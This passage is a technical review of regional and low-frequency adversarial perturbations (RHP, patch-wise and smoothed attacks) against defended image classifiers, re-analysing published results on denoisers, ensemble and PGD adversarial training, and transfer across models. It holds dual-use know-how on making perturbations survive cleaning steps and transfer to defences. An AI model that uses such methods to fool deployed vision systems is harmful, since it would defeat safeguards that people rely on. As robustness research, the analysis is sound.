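Sharma and colleagues attribute the contrast with ImageNet to image size. A 32 × 32 image has few frequencies to restrict, and the narrowest mask in their ImageNet experiments, also 32 × 32 terms, would remove nothing on CIFAR-10. But measured in pixels, some of the masks are comparable. The 16 × 16 mask on CIFAR-10 allows waves that repeat every 4.3 pixels or more, and the 128 × 128 mask on ImageNet allows those that repeat every 4.7 pixels or more. The CIFAR-10 mask lowers attack success by 8 points, while the ImageNet mask raises it against defended models. The two experiments also use different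 kinds of adversarial training, which could matter more than image size.

### Attacks on feature-denoising models

Gao and colleagues provide a test on large images with the same kind of training as the CIFAR-10 model. They attacked three ImageNet classifiers with PGD adversarial training, two of which also have feature denoising, at ε = 16. Their success rate is the increase over the error on clean images. These are the white-box results:

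| Attack | ResNeXt-101, denoising | ResNet-152, denoising | ResNet-152, no denoising |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 67.2% | 68.4% | 71.3% |
| One step, smoothed gradient | 66.7% | 65.3% | 69.8% |
| Ten steps with momentum | 79.0% | 78.5% | 81.5% |
| Ten steps with momentum, smoothed gradient | 72.6% | 73.8% | 77.7% |
| Ten plain steps | 81.6% | 82.5% | 83.7% |
| Ten steps, patch-wise | 86.9% | 86.6% | 88.1% |

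The patch-wise attack, which passes a pixel's overflow on to its neighbours, beats the plain iterative attack by 4 to 5 points on each model. Given the limit, this gap shows only that ten steps of the plain attack did not reach the best perturbation. The reason may have nothing to do with regions, so the gap does not establish a white-box advantage for regional noise.

The two attacks also differ in step size. With plain steps of 1.6, a pixel that reverses direction once falls short of the budget. The patch-wise attack uses steps of 4 here, so a pixel can reverse and still reach the budget. Gao and colleagues tested larger steps without the overflow rule using Inception v3 as the source, but that control is missing for white-box attacks on these three models.

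Their appendix suggests that the overflow contributes little. On the ResNet-152 without denoising, they varied how far the overflow pushes neighbouring pixels. Success was 88.6% with a push of 1, 87.1% with a push of 4 and 77.7% with a push of 16. If the gain came from tying neighbours together, a stronger tie should not lower success by 11 points. Going from 10 to 30 steps did help, raising success from 88.6% to 89.8%, so even the stronger search was still improving after ten.

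The smoothed rows are a more direct test of the regional idea, because each differs from the row above it only in a 15 × 15 smoothing kernel. Smoothing lowered success in all six comparisons, by 0.5 to 6.4 points. Sharma and colleagues found that a single low-frequency step beat a single ordinary step on the ensemble-trained model, but on these models a smoothed step is slightly worse than an ordinary one. The models in both comparisons are ImageNet classifiers, so image size can't explain the difference. The kernel is wider than the 7 × 7 kernel that Sharma and colleagues tried as an alternative to their mask, which may account for part of the loss.

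### What correlated gradients explain

A linear model gives a rough estimate of how much a restriction to regions reduces the attack's effect on the loss. Suppose changing pixel i of a region by δᵢ changes the loss by gᵢδᵢ. The loss can increase by at most ε · Σ|gᵢ| if each pixel can follow its own gradient, and by at most ε · |Σgᵢ| if all pixels must change by the same amount. For four pixels with gradients 3, −1, 2 and 1, these limits are 7ε and 5ε.

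Now let a region have m pixels whose gradients are Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation s, with correlation ρ between any two of them. The sum of the gradients has variance m · s² · (1 + (m − 1)ρ), and the average absolute value of a Gaussian variable is √(2/π) times its standard deviation. The average gains are therefore

unrestricted: √(2/π) · ε · s · m

constant within the region: √(2/π) · ε · s · √(m(1 + (m − 1)ρ))

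and the restricted attack keeps the fraction

√((1 + (m − 1)ρ) / m)

For a column of 299 pixels this gives:

| Correlation between pixels | Share of the full effect |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 |

A column attack loses 94% of the possible effect on a model whose gradient is uncorrelated noise, but less than a third on a model with strongly correlated gradients. This fits the contrast in the pictures. The fraction kept never exceeds 1, so correlated gradients reduce the loss from restricting the attack to columns but can't make the restricted attack stronger than an unrestricted one. A defence may also have shrunk the possible effect itself. If adversarial training cuts s to a tenth, a column attack that keeps 0.71 of the possible effect on the defended model still does less than one that keeps 0.32 on the undefended model.

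The correlation actually falls with distance. The formula still works if we replace the fraction with the square root of the average correlation over all pairs of pixels in the region, including each pixel paired with itself. Suppose the correlation falls by a factor of about 2.7 for every 10 pixels, horizontally or vertically. A column of 299 pixels then keeps 0.25 of the full effect, while a 13 × 13 block keeps 0.68. By this calculation, blocks should be far more effective than columns, but Li and colleagues found the two almost equally effective in transfer attacks, so local correlation can't be the main reason their columns work.

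The same model better explains why columns with random signs do damage. A random perturbation leaves a linear loss unchanged on average, but some patterns raise or lower it much more than others. If each region gets a random sign, the typical change in loss is √(1 + (m − 1)ρ) times as large as with independent static, because the contributions within a region add up instead of cancelling. With ρ = 0.1 and columns of 299 pixels, the factor is 5.5. With the correlation that falls with distance, it is 4.4 for columns and 8.8 for the 13 × 13 blocks.

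A classifier makes an error when any of the 999 wrong classes scores higher than the right one, so larger random changes to the scores cause more errors. This accounts for part of the 14-point effect of random columns on the ensemble-trained model. The same should hold for naturally trained models wherever their gradients are correlated over short distances, and these models are indeed sensitive to stripes and checkerboards.

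### Noise that survives cleaning

Neighbouring pixels tend to be similar in photographs but not in static, and most cleaning steps exploit this difference. The simplest example replaces each pixel with the average of the 3 × 3 square around it. If each pixel is changed independently by +16 or −16, averaging nine pixels reduces the typical size of the change to 16/√9, or about 5.3. If all the pixels in a column share one random sign, the square contains only three independent signs, and the typical size is 16/√3, or about 9.2. Inside a wide region where all nine pixels share the same sign, the filter does not reduce the perturbation.

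| Perturbation, all values ±16 | Root mean square after averaging |
|---|---|
| Independent static | 5.3 |
| Alternating columns | 5.3 |
| Random columns | 9.2 |
| Random 13 × 13 blocks | 14.9 |

A perturbation of alternating columns survives this filter no better than static does, even though each column is uniform. Averaging down a column leaves the perturbation unchanged, but averaging across columns cancels most of it. A perturbation survives the filter when immediately neighbouring pixels change in the same way, and in alternating columns they do so only vertically.

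Median smoothing, the fourth cleaning step in the experiments of Sharma and colleagues, scrambles the noise instead of shrinking it. On a flat part of an image, if nine values are each 16 too high or 16 too low, their median is also off by 16. The share of pixels that keep their original direction of change is 64% for static, 75% for random columns and 100% inside a wide region. An image-specific perturbation depends on those directions, so static loses most of its targeting, while a coarse perturbation keeps it.

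These calculations agree with the grey-box results, where low-frequency perturbations passed all four cleaning steps with little or no loss. Li and colleagues also suggest viewing their attack in terms of denoising, since RHP is less like noise than other perturbations. But surviving cleaning can't be the whole explanation, because RHP adds 24.6 points to the error of the ensemble-trained Inception-ResNet, which has no cleaning step.

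A stronger filter does not solve the problem either. Yin and colleagues found that a naturally trained CIFAR-10 model is sensitive to noise at every frequency except the very lowest. An attacker should therefore easily find errors by searching the frequencies that a filter lets through, which is why Yin and colleagues expect JPEG compression and similar defences to fail.

Newer cleaning methods do not depend on pixels averaging out. Diffusion purification adds random noise to the image, then removes it with a diffusion model, a generator trained on natural images. This is meant to remove the perturbation along with the added noise. In principle, it could also remove a coarse pattern that no photograph would contain.

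Amerehi and Healy (2025), in *Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models*, tested diffusion-based purification on three ImageNet classifiers. Their attacks changed the pixels, the strength of the image's frequency components, the alignment of those components, or a combination. The distortions were mostly high-frequency on a ResNet-50 and in the middle-to-low range on two transformers, ViT-B and Swin-B. Purification restored much of the accuracy in all cases and helped the transformers more than the ResNet. It also reduced accuracy on clean images by an average of 5.6 to 8.6%.

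This result is encouraging for defenders, but the test was mild. Amerehi and Healy penalise the size of the perturbation instead of allowing a fixed budget, and they have to magnify the changes twentyfold to make them visible. They also appear to have computed the attacks on the classifier without the purifier. A column pattern that changes every pixel by ±16 is much larger and would be harder to remove without damaging the photograph.

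### Which perturbations adversarial training covers

Apart from cleaning, the main candidate explanation for why regional noise works is a gap in training. Sharma and colleagues leave open whether low-frequency robustness is inherently difficult or adversarial training rarely produces low-frequency examples. The second possibility fits ensemble adversarial training well. This method takes some of its adversarial images from attacks on the model being trained and the rest from attacks on fixed models. If the fixed models are naturally trained, their gradients look like static. A model can learn to ignore that static and still be vulnerable to other kinds of noise.

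Yin and colleagues found evidence of a trade-off when they added waves to CIFAR-10 test images, one frequency at a time. Adversarial training made the model much more robust at high frequencies but somewhat less robust at the very lowest. With random noise limited to the 3 × 3 lowest frequencies, the naturally trained model made less than half as many errors as the adversarially trained one.

They also measured accuracy under common kinds of image damage, for an adversarially trained model and for one trained with a low-pass filter in front:

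| CIFAR-10 images | Naturally trained | Adversarially trained | Low-pass filter in front |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3% | 87.3% | 92.4% |
| Speckle noise | 70.4% | 81.8% | 75.0% |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7% | 82.1% | 89.3% |
| Reduced contrast | 82.3% | 77.0% | 69.2% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 72.6% | 81.9% |

Both protected models handle noise and blur, which mainly affect high frequencies, better than the naturally trained model does, but they do worse on fog and reduced contrast, which mainly affect low frequencies. Some of the adversarially trained model's deficit comes from its lower accuracy on clean images. Relative to each model's clean accuracy, it loses 10 points to reduced contrast, while the naturally trained model loses 14. It is still more vulnerable to fog, losing 15 points compared with the naturally trained model's 6.

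None of this noise is adversarial, and it is very large. The random low-frequency noise has a root mean square of about 64 on the 0 to 255 scale, eight times the budget that Sharma and colleagues used on CIFAR-10. Its waves span all or nearly all of the image, which makes them far coarser than any column or small block. The experiment shows a weakness to gradual changes in brightness and colour, but regional perturbations at ε = 16 on ImageNet are much smaller and finer than this noise.

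*A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* contradicts a general trade-off. It restricts white-box attacks to one of 64 frequencies at a time and measures the remaining accuracy. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training reverses the pattern, making low-frequency attacks more effective than high-frequency ones, which roughly agrees with Yin and colleagues. On ImageNet and TinyImageNet, it improves robustness at all frequencies, and the overall pattern stays the same.

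This may be the closest thing to a white-box test of regional noise on a defended ImageNet model. The 64 frequencies match the 8 × 8 blocks that JPEG compression uses. If the attacks used such blocks, the lowest frequency shifts each block uniformly, so an attack limited to it is the same as one with an 8 × 8 grid partition. At a budget of 4, the defended model resisted the lowest-frequency attack better than the naturally trained model did.

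The two studies also reach different conclusions about whether training can make a model robust to low-frequency perturbations. Yin and colleagues trained a model on random noise with the same spectrum as fog. It became more robust to low-frequency waves, but its accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suspect that a model can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones, because natural images have most of their content at low frequencies.

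*A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* instead trains models on adversarial perturbations limited to one frequency, and the models then resist attacks at that frequency, even when it is the lowest. The two results are compatible because fog is not additive noise and random noise is not a worst case. The second experiment is the relevant one for adversarial attacks, and it suggests that low-frequency weakness comes from the training examples rather than the problem itself.

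Experiments that weighted the training perturbations towards particular frequencies support the same conclusion. The model most resembled one with standard adversarial training when the low bands got the larger share of the budget. Giving the larger share to the high bands improved accuracy on clean images on ImageNet and TinyImageNet but reduced robustness. Standard adversarial training on these datasets apparently already gets much of its effect from low-frequency perturbations.

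That would explain the split between the attack results. Restricting the attack to low frequencies helped against the ensemble-trained model but not against the CIFAR-10 model with PGD training, and smoothing did not help against the ImageNet models with PGD training. In PGD training, the perturbations come from the model's own current gradients. As the gradients become coarser, so do the perturbations, and the model learns to resist coarse noise too. Ensemble training has less of this feedback because only some of its adversarial examples come from the model being trained, and the rest come from fixed models. None of these studies compared coarse and fine attacks on the same network trained both ways on the same images, so the explanation remains an inference across experiments.

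Newer work also finds that coarse perturbations matter on adversarially trained models, though not only on those models. In *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) computed ordinary attacks and then removed high frequencies from the attacked images. Naturally trained convolutional networks classified the low-frequency part of attacked CIFAR-10 images almost as accurately as that of clean images. Accuracy on the attacked images rose to around 40% as the filter let more detail through, then fell to zero when the high frequencies returned. On adversarially trained networks, the low and middle frequencies of the attacked images were enough to reduce accuracy by themselves.

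The same was true of vision transformers with no adversarial training, and Amerehi and Healy's distortion patterns show a similar difference between a ResNet and transformers. A coarse perturbation therefore does not reliably indicate that a model is defended. Chen and colleagues also measure which part of an unrestricted attack causes the damage, and a restricted attack could still be weaker overall.

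The frequency content of white-box perturbations also varies with the dataset. According to *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026), perturbations for a naturally trained ImageNet transformer have less high-frequency content than those for its CIFAR-10 counterpart, but more mid-frequency content than those for an adversarially trained model.

Bernhard and colleagues made a model rely on coarse features without adversarial training, by rewarding it for giving the same outputs on an image and on a blurred copy. At a budget of about 8, the method gave 41% accuracy under attack on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, but no robustness on CIFAR-10. House numbers are recognisable from low frequencies alone, whereas the useful information in CIFAR-10 is spread over the whole spectrum. Making a model depend on coarse features therefore does not replace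 training it against coarse attacks.

The choice of frequency seems to matter little when the attacker has full access to an undefended model. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) tested vision-language models, which give text answers to questions about images. PGD attacks limited to low frequencies succeeded on 79% of 400 samples at ε = 8, and attacks limited to high frequencies or with no frequency limit were also highly effective. *Frame the adversary* (2026) argues for replacing hand-picked frequency masks with a more flexible way of choosing structure, which seems sensible because the best frequency range depends so much on training, architecture and data.

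### Patterns in the early layers

Li and colleagues hypothesize a different mechanism, in which regional perturbations attack the early layers of a network. Those layers contain many small edge filters, so a regular pattern could plausibly have an outsized effect there.

A simple 3 × 3 filter for vertical edges subtracts the three pixels on the left from the three on the right. Independent static at ±16 produces a typical response of 16 × √6, or about 39. Random columns produce 48 × √2, or about 68, because the three pixels on each side change together. The response to the columns is also constant down the image, so later layers that combine neighbouring responses strengthen it, whereas the responses to static tend to cancel. A filter for horizontal edges doesn't respond to the columns. The pattern therefore concentrates its effect on a few features, which a network may well classify as a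 harp or a curtain.

This makes the hypothesis a plausible explanation for why a fixed pattern can fool many networks, but it is less helpful in explaining why defences fail. Naturally trained networks have edge filters too, and the hypothesis doesn't explain why a defended network should handle stripes any worse. It needs the further assumption that the defence suppresses the network's response to static but leaves its response to regular patterns intact. Ensemble training might do that, since its examples contain plenty of static and few stripes. With this assumption, the hypothesis is no longer an alternative to the training-gap explanation, but a description of how the gap appears inside the network.

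Li and colleagues inferred the hypothesis from the last layer's output, the classes assigned to attacked images, and did not measure the early layers. A direct test would compare a naturally trained model with a defended one of the same architecture, recording how strongly each layer responds to columns and to static of equal size. If the defended model damped the static in its first few layers but let the columns through, that would support both the hypothesis and the training gap. If the models differed only in later layers, that would be evidence against the low-level account.

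## Transfer to defended classifiers

Li and colleagues designed RHP for an attacker who has no access to the defended model, so their main experiment is a transfer attack. They trained the pattern on a naturally trained classifier, added it to 5,000 random images from ImageNet's validation set and measured how much the error of nine defended models rose. They did this with three source models (Inception v3, Inception v4 and Inception-ResNet v2) and at two budgets, ε = 16 and ε = 32.

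The experiments compared RHP with five other attacks. The fast gradient sign method, MIM and DIM compute a new perturbation for every image. The other two are universal: UAP, the iterative method of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, and GAP, the generator network of Poursaeed and colleagues.

### Nine defences at two budgets

These results use Inception v3 as the source. Clean error is a percentage, and the other cells give the rise in error in percentage points, first at ε = 16 and then at ε = 32.

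| Defence | Clean error | Fast gradient sign | MIM | DIM | UAP | GAP | RHP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variance minimisation | 37.4 | 21.9 / 45.3 | 18.2 / 37.1 | 21.9 / 41.0 | 4.8 / 12.1 | 18.5 / 50.1 | 33.0 / 56.9 |
| HGD, the learned denoiser | 18.6 | 2.8 / 20.7 | 7.3 / 18.7 | 11.9 / 32.1 | 1.9 / 11.3 | 1.3 / 37.9 | 26.8 / 57.5 |
| Random resizing and padding | 19.9 | 6.8 / 13.9 | 7.5 / 13.7 | 12.0 / 21.9 | 2.4 / 6.7 | 3.5 / 26.9 | 23.3 / 56.1 |
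| Ensemble-trained Inception v3 (3 models) | 25.0 | 10.0 / 17.9 | 11.4 / 17.3 | 16.7 / 26.1 | 1.0 / 7.8 | 5.5 / 33.3 | 32.5 / 60.8 |
| Ensemble-trained Inception v3 (4 models) | 24.5 | 9.3 / 15.9 | 10.9 / 16.5 | 16.2 / 25.0 | 1.8 / 8.3 | 4.1 / 29.4 | 31.6 / 58.7 |
| Ensemble-trained Inception-ResNet v2 | 21.3 | 6.9 / 13.3 | 7.8 / 13.6 | 10.8 / 19.6 | 1.9 / 5.6 | 3.8 / 22.5 | 24.6 / 57.0 |
| PGD adversarial training | 40.9 | 1.9 / 12.8 | 1.4 / 6.9 | 1.8 / 7.7 | 0.0 / 1.0 | 1.3 / 10.2 | 2.4 / 25.8 |
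| Adversarial logit pairing | 48.6 | 17.0 / 32.3 | 15.3 / 24.4 | 15.5 / 24.7 | 8.0 / 11.5 | 15.6 / 30.0 | 17.8 / 39.4 |
| Feature denoising | 35.1 | 1.6 / 13.3 | 1.0 / 7.5 | 1.3 / 8.2 | −0.1 / 0.4 | 0.6 / 11.1 | 2.4 / 24.5 |
| Average | 30.1 | 8.7 / 20.6 | 9.0 / 17.3 | 12.0 / 22.9 | 2.4 / 7.2 | 6.0 / 27.9 | 21.6 / 48.5 |

The paper's headline result, an average improvement of 14.0%, is a difference in percentage points. At ε = 16, RHP averages 21.6 points, which is 12.9 above the fast gradient sign method, 12.6 above MIM, 9.6 above DIM, 19.2 above UAP and 15.6 above GAP. The mean of these five leads is 14.0. UAP and GAP have little effect at this budget, which raises the mean, so the 9.6-point lead over DIM, the strongest rival, is a fairer summary.

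Averaging over the defences also mixes very different results. At ε = 16, RHP adds 23 to 33 points to the error of the three models that clean or transform their input and the three with ensemble adversarial training. It adds only 2.4 points, or about 120 of the 5,000 images, to the error of the PGD-trained model and the feature-denoising model. On the PGD-trained model, it beats the fast gradient sign method by 0.5 points, or 25 images. RHP adds 17.8 points to the error of the logit-pairing model, but the fast gradient sign method adds 17.0, so that model has no particular weakness to columns. Li and colleagues' claim that RHP "successfully attacks" all nine defences is too generous at this budget.

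At ε = 32, RHP raises the error rate by about 25 percentage points even on the two hardest models, roughly twice as much as any rival attack. The feature-denoising model was trained against perturbations of up to 16, half the size used here, but it still has the lowest total error of the nine models, at 59.6%. The model defended by total variance minimisation misclassifies 94.3% of images.

RHP and GAP, which are both universal attacks, gain the most from the larger budget. GAP rises from 6.0 points to 27.9 and overtakes DIM, which rises from 12.0 to 22.9. One possible explanation is that a network under a universal attack in effect classifies the pattern and treats the photograph as background. A fixed pattern would then have little effect until it was strong enough to outweigh the photograph, and a large effect after that. UAP, the third universal attack, gains only 4.8 points, so its pattern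 may still be too weak at ε = 32.

Wider bands work slightly better on the two hardest models. When Li and colleagues varied the number of regions, the rise in error at ε = 16 peaked at 38 regions, with 3.9 points on the PGD-trained model and 3.6 on the feature-denoising one. The same 38-region pattern does unusually badly on the other seven defences, but given its results on these two models, a failed training run can't be the explanation. They argue that strong defences are better at removing noise and that a pattern with few regions looks less like noise. This is plausible, but it rests on single training runs and a gain of less than 1.5 points over the default columns.

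The choice of source model affects the rivals more than it affects RHP. These are average rises in error over the nine defences:

| Source | DIM, ε = 16 | RHP, ε = 16 | DIM, ε = 32 | RHP, ε = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 12.0 | 21.6 | 22.9 | 48.5 |
| Inception v4 | 13.6 | 20.1 | 24.9 | 51.2 |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 17.3 | 22.5 | 30.1 | 52.6 |

With Inception-ResNet v2 as the source, RHP's lead over DIM at ε = 16 falls to 5.2 points, and on HGD it is only 3.2. DIM does very slightly better on the PGD-trained model. Inception v3 was therefore a favourable source for RHP in the main comparison. RHP's average stays within 2.5 points whichever source the attacker picks. This would be expected if much of the effect comes from the columns themselves, which do damage even with random signs.

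### The same split with patch-wise noise

Gao and colleagues tested their patch-wise attack on the same kinds of defended model, and plain iteration again transferred less well than the smoothed and patch-wise attacks. They used 1,000 images from the 2017 NIPS competition at ε = 16. With Inception v3 as the source, plain iteration fooled the three ensemble-trained models on 5.5% to 12.1% of images, compared with 22.7% to 30.8% for a single smoothed step and 28.8% to 39.5% for the patch-wise attack.

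They then computed perturbations on four naturally trained models at once. The figures for the feature-denoising model exclude images it misclassified without an attack.

| Attack from four naturally trained sources | Ensemble-trained Inception-ResNet v2 | Feature-denoising ResNeXt-101 |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 13.5% | 3.1% |
| One smoothed step | 31.5% | 6.1% |
| Ten plain steps | 16.0% | 0.7% |
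| Patch-wise | 51.3% | 8.7% |
| Patch-wise with smoothing | 74.0% | 11.5% |
| Smoothing, momentum and diverse inputs | 76.6% | 6.1% |
| Patch-wise with smoothing and diverse inputs | 83.4% | 11.7% |

Correlating neighbouring pixels helps against both models. Smoothing a single-step attack roughly doubles its success rate on each, and the patch-wise attack does far better than the plain iterative one. But the best attack reaches only 11.7% on the feature-denoising model, compared with 83.4% on the ensemble-trained one. Correlation multiplies the success rate a transfer attack already has, and that rate is very low against PGD-trained models.

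Hand-drawn patterns also transfer poorly to PGD-trained models. The concentric circles of Zhang, Zhang and colleagues fooled the two ensemble-trained Inception v3 models on 61.1% and 61.9% of images. On three PGD-trained models, two of them with feature denoising, a single large set of circles raised the error by only 4.9 to 6.2 points. When Zhang, Zhang and colleagues ran the patch-wise attack with smoothing and diverse inputs, it raised the error on those models by 3.1 to 4.0 points, well below the figures that Gao and colleagues report. They seem to have kept the kernel at 3 × 3, whereas Gao and colleagues recommend 21 × 21 for this case. They also used different sources and images from Gao and colleagues.

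The PGD-trained models are much less resistant when the attacker chooses a better source model. Gao and colleagues also computed perturbations on each of the three PGD-trained models and tried them on the other two. A plain ten-step attack succeeded on 55.1% to 57.7% of images, and the patch-wise attack on 60.8% to 62.7%. The three models share a training recipe, which probably helps the attack considerably, but the attacker still had no access to the target model.

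With these sources, smoothing lowered the success of the momentum attack on all six pairs of models, by 2.3 to 5.3 points, though it helped slightly when the attack also used diverse inputs. The gradients of these sources are already coarse, so smoothing them with a 15 × 15 kernel probably does little except remove information.

PGD-trained sources work much better against PGD-trained targets, so a test that uses only naturally trained sources makes those targets look safer than they are. Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, argue that nobody can test every possible source. They recommend choosing at least one that resembles the target and one that doesn't, based on how similarly the networks respond internally to the same images. All three sources that Li and colleagues used are naturally trained networks of the Inception family. The gradient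 transformer module would also accept gradients from a PGD-trained model, so the obvious experiment is to use such a model as the source against the two defences that RHP barely affects.

### Visible patterns and the limits of ε

Li and colleagues call perturbations at these budgets "quasi-imperceptible", which is hard to accept for column perturbations. At ε = 16, neighbouring columns that match in the photograph can end up 32 levels apart, an eighth of the full brightness range. At ε = 32, the difference can reach 64 levels, a quarter of the range.

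At the same ε, stripes are easier to see than static. Someone looking at a picture from further away averages neighbouring pixels, much as a smoothing filter does, and this weakens static more than it weakens random columns or wide blocks. Regional noise survives a cleaning step for the same reason. Comparing attacks at equal ε therefore favours the coarse attack, because it is allowed to be more visible.

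In *IDATA*, Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the patch-wise attack and the diverse-input attack without momentum at default settings from four source models. They computed the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the feature statistics of two sets of images. A lower value means the attacked images look more like real photographs.

| Source | Diverse inputs | Patch-wise |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 85.3 | 97.9 |
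| Inception v3 | 67.1 | 92.5 |
| Swin-B | 65.7 | 89.7 |
| Mixer-B | 67.8 | 87.8 |

Clean images score 57.8, so the patch-wise images are clearly further from normal in every row. The results are less clear on LPIPS, a second score that compares each attacked image with its original. The two attacks score similarly for three of the sources, but the patch-wise images score far worse for the fourth.

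Using ε as the budget is reasonable. Adversarial training is normally meant to make a model robust to every perturbation within the budget, so a visible pattern that fools the model within it is still a failure of the defence. Also, in many systems nobody looks at the images, so visibility doesn't matter. But the visibility objection weakens the claim that regional noise is a *stronger* attack. Supporting that claim would require comparing columns and static at the same level of visibility, for example by lowering ε for the columns until viewers notice both equally often. Pan and colleagues do something similar in one comparison, where they hold LPIPS at or below 0.14 for every attack, but no such comparison exists for RHP.

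The choice of ε also changes the conclusion about particular defences. The PGD-trained model looks almost immune to RHP at ε = 16, but RHP fools it on a quarter of all images at ε = 32. Cox and Bunzel recommend testing at several budgets for this reason, and testing at two is better than testing at only one, as many attack papers do. Plotting results from ε = 4 to 32 would show the budget at which the resistance starts to fail.

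### Missing comparisons

The five baseline attacks compared with RHP date from 2014 to 2018, and none was designed for defended models. The translation-invariant attack, which smooths the gradient, was designed for them, but it came out in April 2019, the same month as RHP's first version. Its absence from that version is understandable, but the 2020 version uses the same five baselines.

The results of Li and colleagues can be roughly compared with those of Gao and colleagues, who used the same source, budget and ensemble-trained targets. Gao and colleagues used images that the models mostly classify correctly, so the table converts the results of Li and colleagues to a share of the images that each model classified correctly before the attack. Both papers include results for MIM, which give an idea of how closely the two sets agree.

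| Ensemble-trained target | MIM (Li) | MIM (Gao) | RHP (Li) | Patch-wise (Gao) | Smoothing, momentum and diverse inputs (Gao) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 (3 models) | 15.2% | 21.9% | 43.3% | 39.3% | 50.7% |
| Inception v3 (4 models) | 14.4% | 21.1% | 41.9% | 39.5% | 50.3% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 9.9% | 10.5% | 31.3% | 28.8% | 39.5% |

RHP performs about as well as the patch-wise attack and worse than the strongest combination. MIM scores somewhat higher in the second set of results, so RHP might score a little higher there too. This is a good result for one fixed pattern against attacks that compute a new perturbation for every image. Still, RHP would probably have led the table by only a little, or not at all, if the table had included the translation-invariant attack. The attacks that match or beat RHP also correlate neighbouring pixels, so the comparison supports regional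 correlation in general more than it supports the use of columns.

Li and colleagues expect RHP to be strong in targeted attacks, where the attacker wants one particular wrong class, but they did not test this. The result is hard to guess from the untargeted experiments. Targeted transfer failed completely for Sharma and colleagues, with or without a low-frequency mask. RHP's columns already push images towards harps and window screens, so making a model predict "harp" might be feasible, but plain columns are much less useful for making it predict a particular breed of dog.

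### What became of the nine defences

By the time RHP appeared, attackers with full access had already broken several of its targets. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) reduced accuracy to 0% against both input transformations. Total variance minimisation has no useful gradient, so they ran it normally on the forward pass and computed the gradient as if it returned the image unchanged. This approximation works because the cleaned image is close to the original. For random resizing and padding, they averaged the gradient over many random draws to find a perturbation that works across different image sizes and positions.

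Attacking HGD required no such trick, because a denoising network is differentiable. Later in 2018, Athalye and Carlini attacked the denoiser and classifier together and again reduced accuracy to 0%. In the same year, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye reduced the accuracy of a model trained with adversarial logit pairing to 0.6%. Ensemble adversarial training was designed to resist transfer attacks, and a ten-step attack with full access to the model fools the ensemble-trained Inception-ResNet on nearly every image.

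The remaining defense is PGD training, with or without feature denoising. Later attacks have lowered its reported accuracy, but not to zero at modest perturbation budgets. At ε = 16, even these models fail on most images when the attacker has full access.

White-box attacks in 2018 had already broken the defences that RHP defeats, but they needed access to the defended model's weights and, in most cases, its cleaning step, while RHP needs neither. A cleaning step is most useful against outsiders who don't know it is there, and a fixed pattern from a public classifier gets past it. RHP's result is therefore more damaging to these defences than the white-box attacks were. It is much weaker evidence about PGD training, where the attack mostly fails at ε = 16.

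Researchers still test attacks on the broken defences. *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack* (2023) tests its attack on HGD, random resizing and ensemble-trained models, alongside newer defences. In 2026, Pan and colleagues still use the three ensemble-trained models and an adversarially trained Inception v3, but no PGD-trained model. High success rates on these targets count for less because they are among the easier defences to attack.

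### Current defended classifiers

Nobody appears to have rerun RHP on a current adversarially trained model, a vision transformer or a diffusion purifier. Shaar and colleagues compare their attack with seven others, and Pan and colleagues' comparison covers eight, but neither includes RHP. This section therefore relies on related attacks and some simple arithmetic.

The usual reference for adversarially trained models is RobustBench, a public leaderboard. It ranks ImageNet models by their accuracy at ε = 4 under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, counts 30 such models, with an average accuracy of 73.1% on clean images and 46.7% under attack. The best is a Swin-L transformer, with 78.8% on clean images and 62.1% under attack. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so the best current models may be more robust. *Adversarial robustness does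 not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) still draws on the same leaderboard, and the four robust models it focuses on were all adversarially trained at ε = 4.

These scores already include a test with stripes, because Square Attack, one of AutoAttack's four attacks, starts from random stripes. An image counts as correctly classified only if the model withstands all four, so stripes and squares at ε = 4 also failed on the 62.1% of images that the Swin-L classifies correctly. An RHP pattern at ε = 4 also lies within the set of perturbations that AutoAttack searches with full access to the model. RHP would therefore be very unlikely to add more error than the 16.7 points that AutoAttack adds on this model, and a fixed pattern from another network would probably add far less.

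The result at ε = 16 is much harder to predict. The current models were trained at a quarter of that budget, whereas the feature-denoising model from 2018 was trained at the full 16. When RHP's budget was raised to 32, twice what that older model was trained on, its damage rose from 2.4 points to 24.5. The current models have much better architectures and clean accuracy, but they could still be more vulnerable to RHP at ε = 16 than the older one. Someone could test this in an afternoon, since the pattern and the models are both public.

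For vision transformers, Pan and colleagues reran the patch-wise attack on models without a defence. The table gives error rates on two of them, ViT-B and DeiT-B, which misclassify 6.3% and 5.5% of the clean images:

| Source | ViT-B: diverse inputs | ViT-B: patch-wise | DeiT-B: diverse inputs | DeiT-B: patch-wise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 18.4% | 34.7% | 19.5% | 34.3% |
| Inception v3 | 15.4% | 25.7% | 13.3% | 18.1% |
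| Swin-B | 33.4% | 51.2% | 42.8% | 47.6% |
| Mixer-B | 26.5% | 23.4% | 27.3% | 25.0% |

The patch-wise attack does better from the first three sources, which are two convolutional networks and a transformer. With ResNet-50 as the source, it also leads on the convolutional Inception v3 (76.0% against 65.5%), so its advantage is not specific to transformers, though the two attacks are almost equal on VGG-19 (75.9% and 75.8%). The lead disappears when the source is Mixer-B, which has no convolutions or attention. There, the patch-wise attack also does worse on the ensemble-trained models, fooling them on 12.2% to 25.5% of images, against 20.5% to 34.7% for diverse inputs. Gao and colleagues found the reverse with convolutional sources. The default settings may lack the wider kernel that they recommend for ensemble-trained targets, but the result still suggests that the benefit of patch-wise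 noise depends on the source.

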